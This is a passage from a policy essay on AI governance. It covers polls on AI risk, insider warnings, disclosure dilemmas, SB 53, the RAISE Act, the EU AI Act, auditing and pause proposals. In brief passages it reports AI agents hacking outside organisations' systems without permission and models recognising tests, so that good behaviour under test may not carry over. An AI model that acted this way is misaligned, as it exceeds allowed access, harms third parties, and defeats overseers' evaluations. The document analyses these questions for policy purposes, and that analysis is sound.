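Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and there is no consistent sign that it made them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level after adjustment, and the larger June study did not reproduce it.

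In June, though, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly the same as that of immediate harms. It's hard to believe they meant this literally, so ten-point ratings may be a poor guide to how people weigh one harm against another.

The experiments also measured individuals who had just read a handful of headlines. A person can raise both ratings at once, but a legislative committee can't spend the same morning on both extinction and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat chatbots as human, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

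### Opinion polls

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, less than two weeks after the AI executives called for a slower pace, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

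The September warnings probably did not create this opinion. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the share at 63%, even though 16% of respondents were not sure. Politicians' behaviour changed more noticeably. In mid-September, 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so they could do something about AI.

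People who think AI is developing too fast could support any of the six demands, or none of them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher, wanted protection for children and for privacy. A limit on training frontier models might do little for either of them. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but that doesn't show what they want it to do.

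Campaigners tend to report a single figure for support of two separate demands. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That wording will attract people who want regulation but don't much care about speed. Team Human cites 68% support for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

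Agreement with a general statement also varies a lot between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the exact words of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither group had to consider the trade-offs of making extinction risk a global priority.

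When a poll question concerns a particular law, its wording can reverse the result. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to follow safety protocols and undergo audits. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey of 1,018 likely voters. The institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who is sceptical of regulation. Given a description of the bill and an argument from each side, 62% of respondents supported it and 25% opposed it.

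In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28% supported the same bill and 46% opposed it. The question, which The American Prospect printed, included a warning about enormous fines for small startups that failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" and a statement that some people expected companies to leave the state. The chamber replied that the question came directly from language in the bill.

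Even the jointly written survey gave three different margins. The bill's supporters led by 37 points after voters heard the basic description, by 26 after they considered the arguments at greater length, and by 15 after they heard which public figures were on each side. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill about two weeks later. The veto was fairly safe politically because AI mattered less to voters than other issues, as the AI Policy Institute had acknowledged.

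Polls are therefore good evidence that most voters will not oppose a politician who tries to slow AI, but weak evidence that voters understand a given law, would accept its drawbacks, or would punish anyone for blocking it.

### Citizens' deliberation

Deliberative polling aims to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially. Political camps may also move closer together on complex policy questions, but this is less likely when the issue is mainly a symbol of identity.

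The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* applied this method to an actual statute in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which concerns software that helps make decisions in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The organisers used control groups of 273 and 67 people to separate the effect of deliberating from other influences.

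This comes much closer to measuring support for a law than a question about speed does, but the groups were small. If about half of each group favoured a provision, chance could easily produce a gap of 9 points between the two national groups, or 18 points between the Colorado groups. The act also covers narrow decision-making software, so even a clear result would reveal little about support for slowing frontier models.

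In December 2024, the civic group vTaiwan held a workshop in Taiwan on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compared participants' opinions before and after the workshop. It found that 53.1% changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed their position on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Since about half changed their answer on disclosure after one workshop, a poll on the same question probably records many first impressions.

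The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a cheaper method, a questionnaire that briefs people before asking for their views. But a briefing can also influence the answers. This one included examples of AI programs that had broken regulations without being told to, given false information, or treated some groups unfairly.

Companies can also consult the public directly. In November 2025, Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), Meta and other firms held a deliberative forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. A company can change a product in response to a forum like this without waiting for a law, but it can also ignore the results, and it is unlikely to ask whether it should build the product at all.

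### Warnings from inside the companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

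The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

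California made part of this compulsory with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the public or a breach of the act, and it requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the ban on retaliation protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

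European law gives more protection to people who go public. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive sometimes protects public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to respond, but only if there is a breach to report.

Jacob Coxon's warning would probably have fallen outside both laws, because he alleged no illegal conduct and went straight to the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He complained that their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake, and that researchers who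 could see the hazards carried on for fear of being overtaken. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

The story changed slightly as it spread. Coxon had written that the companies were "gambling with our lives", which became "playing" in AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). More importantly, ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A warning is harder to dismiss as professional habit when it comes from someone who helped make the models more capable.

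Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Amodei's essay followed that Saturday.

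This looks a lot like Granovetter's engineers speaking up one after another. But the order of events doesn't prove that Coxon persuaded anyone. Clark had already spoken, and Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind.

### Whether warnings backfire

Many people suspect that companies use warnings as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. An essay in the online magazine Flux asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that publicizing a hypothetical threat is far easier for companies than dealing with the harm they already do. Berkowitz reported that Sacks suspected an attempt at *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

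OpenAI's record gives this some support. The extinction statement that Altman signed in 2023 required nothing of the company. The following year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed requirements on it, and said that such rules should be federal. But Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Advertising is also a poor explanation for Hubinger's post, because few companies would choose to announce that they have no plan for their most serious problem. A self-interested warning can still be true, but it makes sense to give more weight to people who don't profit from AI and to warnings that go against the speaker's interests.

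Warnings may also attract competitors. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent many years warning that AI could wipe out humanity, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Attracting competitors was a major drawback of warnings when hardly any investors took AGI seriously. It is probably a smaller one today, because AI companies' sales attract rivals more than any warning could, and a new entrant needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Warnings may still spur governments to compete, since a minister who hears that AI could overpower everyone may conclude that his own country had better build it first.

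Public argument could also turn AI into a party issue, which would make any law vulnerable to the next change of government. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap is wide, but both figures are majorities, and the parties hardly differ on keeping AI under human control. They disagree more about the environment, which matters more to Democrats, and about competing with China, which matters more to Republicans. President Trump has cited China in opposing a slowdown, and some Republican voters may come to follow him. If views on AI become part of party identity, deliberation of Fishkin's kind will be less able to bring people together, so there is a case for holding it early.

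### What should stay secret

Some information is dangerous to publish, however good the intentions. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals were plausibly good in both the short and the long run. He thought that sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities would mostly do good at first, but could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives, leaving the leading developer less room to be cautious.

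On this view, a company can safely publish its safety plans but should be careful about explaining how it speeds up its research. Anthropic and METR faced this problem in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

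Bostrom's argument supports the redaction if that reason is correct. But information that would help competitors is commercially valuable, so Anthropic had a motive to withhold it whether or not publication would have been dangerous. Readers can't tell how much each consideration mattered, and have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they haven't seen. A second evaluator with full access could check it without revealing the information to competitors.

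In early December a similar dispute arose over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

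The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

The strength of this argument depends on how easily others could find the same weaknesses. Suppose five other groups are looking for a weakness, and each has a 10% chance per year of finding it. The chance that it stays secret for three years is then only 21%. If each group's chance is 1% per year, the chance rises to 86%. As widely available models become more capable, the real situation probably moves closer to the first case.

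The history of SHA-1, a once common method of checking that nobody has altered a file, also supports Goldwasser's position. Researchers published a theoretical weakness in 2005, but nobody demonstrated a practical attack until 2017. Users had twelve years to switch to something better, although many were slow to do it.

An attack that worked immediately would be much harder to handle. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, but replacing a cryptographic standard across the world takes years. Publishing the method would expose everyone until the replacement was finished, but without any warning nobody would have a reason to start. The companies could advise people to abandon a particular standard without explaining how to break it, though even then attackers would know where to look.

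## Rules on disclosure, testing and inspection

Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence to redact, and decided with OpenAI how much to reveal about the weaknesses in cryptography. AI companies still make most of these decisions themselves, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now limit their freedom. The three laws determine who has to produce evidence about a model's dangers, who sees it, and what happens if it looks bad. None of them sets a speed for AI development, but a government that wanted to enforce a slowdown would need much of the same evidence.

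### Which companies the laws cover

All three laws single out models by the amount of compute used to train them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same thresholds in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings it under the EU's strictest duties. A company training a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29 days.

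| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
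| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Europe, models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended its act in July 2026, but the postponement that The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* covers high-risk uses such as hiring software, not these models.

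A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The American fines are too small to deter a company that expects to gain a lot by breaking the rules, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might hurt it more than the fine.

Illinois also has a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as a mixture of transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) complained that many state AI laws have no expiry date and produce too little evidence on whether they work. SB 53 has no expiry date, but it requires officials to review its definitions every year and to publish annual figures on incidents, starting in January 2027.

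### Published safety plans

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

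The company supplies the evidence and also writes the standard. But its voluntary promises are close to binding, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own plan or makes misleading statements about it.

SB 53 gives careful companies a reason to write vague plans that promise little, because specific plans carry more legal risk. A promise to stop using a model when it reaches a stated score on a stated test is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate mitigations". A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it can redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes.

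*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists how detailed these plans should be among the choices California must make in implementing the law. The report defends the general approach by arguing that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, while waiting could leave people exposed. A disclosure law at least produces evidence for a better law later. In 2025, Amodei gave much the same reason for supporting only transparency laws, but he now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify stronger ones.

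### Incident reports

In California, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the report. In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York's reporting deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't easily gain time by delaying its conclusion.

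The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the narrower approach a mistake. Under the law, stealing a model, tampering with it or losing control of it counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A swarm of agents that breaks into a software-sharing site without hurting anyone could easily fall outside all of these categories.

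New York's definitions are nearly identical, so the RAISE Act probably has the same gap, though the new office can add reporting requirements. Europe's code of practice is broader. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The public will have trouble noticing, because California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous totals. Fines for failing to report don't help much when nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

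### Risk assessments before training or internal use

OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have applied too late. Companies also use unreleased models to write code and do research, which is where recursive self-improvement would start.

SB 53 only lightly regulates developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Their published plans must address internal use, but each company largely decides how thoroughly to assess the risk. Neither state requires an assessment before training begins.

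AI can also change a lot in the three months between summaries. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by 68% in that time. Officials may be reading about models that the company has already replaced. Singer's team says recursive self-improvement is a problem that California still has to deal with.

The developer makes the assessment itself here, and no official has to approve the result before work continues. METR found that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, which is a good reason to want someone other than the developer to check.

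### Outside testing

Neither California nor New York requires outside testing. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and developers may use none. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

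California has since passed two laws on auditors (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate voted for the requirement in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version of the bill omits it, and negotiators had still not agreed on 3 December. The provision will fail if the two chambers can't agree by 5 January.

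The EU requires developers to evaluate AI models that pose systemic risk and to try to make them misbehave. Its code of practice generally calls for outside evaluators to take part, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

Passing a test is limited evidence that an AI model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously hard to build. One reason is that dangerous behaviour can be rare. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 uses, an evaluator who runs 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but with ten million uses a day it would happen about a thousand times daily. Some models also recognise tests, so good behaviour under test might not carry over to ordinary use.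 Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. Evaluators usually audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

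AI companies could copy the central fund and the random assignment fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because judging whether a model is dangerous leaves more room for competent evaluators to disagree than reading a smoke meter does. There are also few people to do the work. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

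### Embedded evaluators

An outside tester usually sees a finished model for a short time. An embedded evaluator can also see how the company trained it, which tests it failed along the way, and which staff objected. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Testing the finished model would almost certainly not have revealed those dismissals, but someone reading the company's internal messages might have noticed them.

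The company still supplies the evidence, but the evaluator chooses where to look. The consequences of a bad finding are much less settled. When a bank supervisor finds a problem, the supervisor's agency can order the bank to fix it. Evaluators who work with Anthropic under a voluntary commitment have no such agency to enforce their findings, so their influence depends on the terms they agreed to, their freedom to publish, and the company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

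Legal power to inspect a company isn't always enough. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades while its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld some information, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. An AI company could similarly comply on paper by giving evaluators desks while keeping important discussions in channels they can't read. It could also give them more documents than they can review, or hire evaluators who hope to work there permanently.

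A few rules would make it harder for a company to influence its evaluators. Evaluators could choose which documents to read, report serious findings directly to a regulator, and face a waiting period before taking a job at the company. A law could also stop the company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, because evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to soften their criticism.

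### A power to block a model

This evidence can prevent a dangerous release only if somebody can act on it. Moses pointed out that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

SB 1047 came close to doing so. Besides the safety protocols and audits already mentioned, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Fines for the worst violations could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or at least $10 million, and 30% for repeat violations. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might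 be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same compute threshold.

After the hacking incidents, Newsom revived parts of the bill in an order of September 2026, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. According to Moses, the order directed agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent checks, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. The legislature would have to turn most of the recommendations into law. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators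 voted for it to take effect sooner.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a national version modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects, would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and protect against political favouritism. His concern is reasonable, since an official who could block any model could use that power to punish a company for its politics.

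The European Commission can already demand access to a model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Developers don't need its approval in advance, though, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach the market.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company's expertise to regulate it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft only after the second. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on the companies' expertise. It could ask each company for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but it would still need staff who could find the flaws in that argument.

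An order to withdraw a model comes too late if the developer has already published its weights (the numbers that make it work), since anyone may have a copy. Blocking a release also doesn't stop the developer from using the model to build its successor.

### What the federal government has done

The Trump administration at first opposed most of these rules. In January 2025 the president ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and his action plan that July treated AI as a race with China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a more careful policy since then. In August 2026 the government introduced a voluntary review of frontier models before release. A company can decline the review, or take part and ignore the result.

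On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about today's frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained. The companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

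1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

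Compare the accord with the first three principles in Amodei's November essay:

| Amodei's principle | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers publish their own method and summaries of the results | Developers monitor models during training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Developers disclose whether outsiders took part | An outside auditor checks the controls |
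| Embedded evaluators | Not required | Outside evaluators, but no promise of employee-like access |

The accord's terms go further than the state laws, since they cover training and call for an outside auditor. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also promised to appoint an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

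### The dispute over preemption

*Preemption* means that a national law stops states from making their own rules on the same matter. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that would supersede state laws, according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as a proposal that creates no new regulatory body. Congress would have to turn the framework into law. Meanwhile, a Justice Department task force is targeting some state AI laws, including California's.

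Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from having to follow 50 different sets of state rules. So far the differences are fairly small. California and New York use the same thresholds and much of the same wording, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. The problem would become serious if one state required something that another prohibited, or if many states each demanded their own audit of the same model. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject, so the state's legislators evidently saw some value in uniformity. It also lets California accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule.

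In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to be "primarily" a minimum standard that states could add to in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law preempt state law on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content, but only very narrowly on frontier safety. Mowshowitz's position is stronger while federal obligations are voluntary, because preemption would remove the only binding American rules. Preemption would be easier to defend if federal law made testing compulsory.

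Such a law has become somewhat more likely. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders want to pass an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

The best evidence for voluntary commitments is that companies have disclosed incidents they may not have had to. OpenAI disclosed its hacking incident even though SB 53 didn't cover it, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one incident. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Voluntary measures are also quick to change. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor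 at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

These cases show that companies sometimes behave well without a legal duty, but not how often they stay silent, because outsiders can't count unreported incidents. Even a selfish company has reason to disclose a hack early, since the victims may discover it anyway.

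Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. In March 2025, after the deadline they had accepted for publishing safety plans, METR could find only twelve companies that had done so. That same month Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. These promises were easy to keep. A company that publishes a report late when it is busy will find it much harder to hold back a finished model while rivals are selling theirs.

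Binding law therefore matters most for the expensive measures. It covers companies that never signed voluntary commitments, still applies when executives change their minds, and lets a careful company rely on its rivals following the same rules. A badly written law has less of an advantage, and SB 53 failed to cover the first major incident of the kind its supporters feared. But California can amend the law's definitions, whereas it has no power to make a company renew a commitment.

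### Why liability leaves gaps

Victims of an AI accident may be able to sue even if the company broke no safety rule. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of such lawsuits works. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, which is clearly true of AI. It works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm or has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit.

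A company's inability to pay damages matters most in the largest disasters, but companies can escape lawsuits over smaller ones too. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a company can argue that the attacker was responsible or that another model would have done the same. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It is worth doing because it prevents $200 million in expected harm. But if victims would recover their losses only 30% of the time, it saves the company $60 million in expected damages, and a company that considers only its own costs will skip it.

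A rule requiring the tests avoids this problem because a regulator can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. Liability still gives companies a reason to deal with dangers the rule doesn't cover. Amodei thinks that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Under SB 813, an audit by a state-approved body is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. If courts gave such audits too much weight, companies would look for the most lenient auditor, as the factories in Gujarat had strong reason to do.

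## Ways to slow development within one country

A company can pass every test and audit without slowing down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argued that any government measure to slow development must either cut an input, such as compute or the labour of people and AI models, or require safeguards that make the same inputs less productive.

Most of the detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Larsen and Dean and is best known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The group wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in about a week after the staff letter of July 2026. The paper set out four options: a pause, minimum shares of compute for approved uses, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk. In November the group added a direct cap on research compute.

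### A temporary pause

A pause has to cover the models a company keeps for itself as well as those it sells. The Project's simplest way to enforce this is to require companies to use all their compute for *inference* for outside customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. Any chip that isn't serving a customer has to sit idle. Auditors then only have to check whether a job is for a customer, not work out what a piece of research is for.

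Some progress would continue anyway, since engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models and companies could stockpile training data to use after the pause. The rule would also stop safety experiments, which is a more awkward problem. The Project would like to exempt them but sees no quick way to tell them apart from research that makes models more capable. Without the exemption, a pause would give alignment researchers more time but take away the compute they need.

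A company could also pause by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described how a company could stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and products. If rivals don't follow, it resumes training, which limits how much it loses by going first. The company can define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than defining one for a whole industry. Irving doubted that a promise to pause if others do would be easier for companies, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

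The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down now "with essentially no further preparation". Some commenters on its post disagreed. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute shares or training runs. The president might try the Defense Production Act, but its power to allocate materials is meant to increase production, not limit it. The main emergency-powers statute looks weaker since the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. An ordinary regulation often takes 12 to 24 months to write, and companies can then sue. Another commenter replied that Congress passed laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the pandemic. Although a pause is quick to design, the government could be slow to order one without a visible emergency.

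### Minimum shares of compute

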